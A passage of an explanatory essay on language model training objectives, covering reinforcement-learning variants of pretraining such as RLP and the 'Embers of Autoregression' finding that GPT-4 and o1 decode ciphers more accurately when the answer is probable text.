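The term "pre-training" fits this experiment only loosely, because the starting model had 14 billion parameters and had already learned to reason, and the training text consisted of 4,428 mathematics problems with solutions. The experiment doesn't show that rewards could replace next-token loss from the beginning, when a model can't yet write any reasoning.

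*RLP* (2025) describes a method that stays closer to likelihood. The model writes a thought before each prediction, and the reward is how much the thought raises the log probability of the actual next token. A thought that raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a reward of ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92 nats. The training includes no ordinary next-token loss. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) instead has the model reason about the next segment of text.

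In all of these methods the text still supplies the right answers, so researchers can use them without human graders. But the developers changed the gradient to improve reasoning. If their purpose were likelihood, the method of Dong and colleagues would be a strange choice, because a model can receive more reward while its probabilities get worse.

### Explaining a model's mistakes

The training loss matters most for explaining how models fail. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) propose to understand a language model through the problem it was trained to solve, which they divide into the training task, the distribution of the training text and the architecture. If the task was to predict text, a model should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where that probability shouldn't matter.

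In a simple cipher, each letter stands for another letter, so the decoding method is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

OpenAI's aim of building a capable assistant would not, on its own, give any reason to expect this gap. The gap would make sense if the model combines evidence from the cipher with how probable each message is in English. Suppose the evidence favours the correct message over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong message is 100 times as probable in English. The wrong message is then five times as probable overall. If the model could decode every letter with certainty, the evidence would outweigh any difference in how probable the messages are in English, and the gap would disappear.

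The same group later tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the answer or the task was more probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

These results concern models from 2023 and 2024, and later models may be less sensitive to probability. They also don't show that GPT-4 or o1 was trying to write probable text, because a behavior that lowered the loss in pretraining can persist after developers change the training signal, whether or not the model has a goal.

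McCoy and colleagues say that considering the problem a model was trained to solve can also make its successes more impressive. A program built to decode ciphers would be unremarkable if it decoded half of them, but it is much more surprising that a system trained mainly to predict text can decode any.
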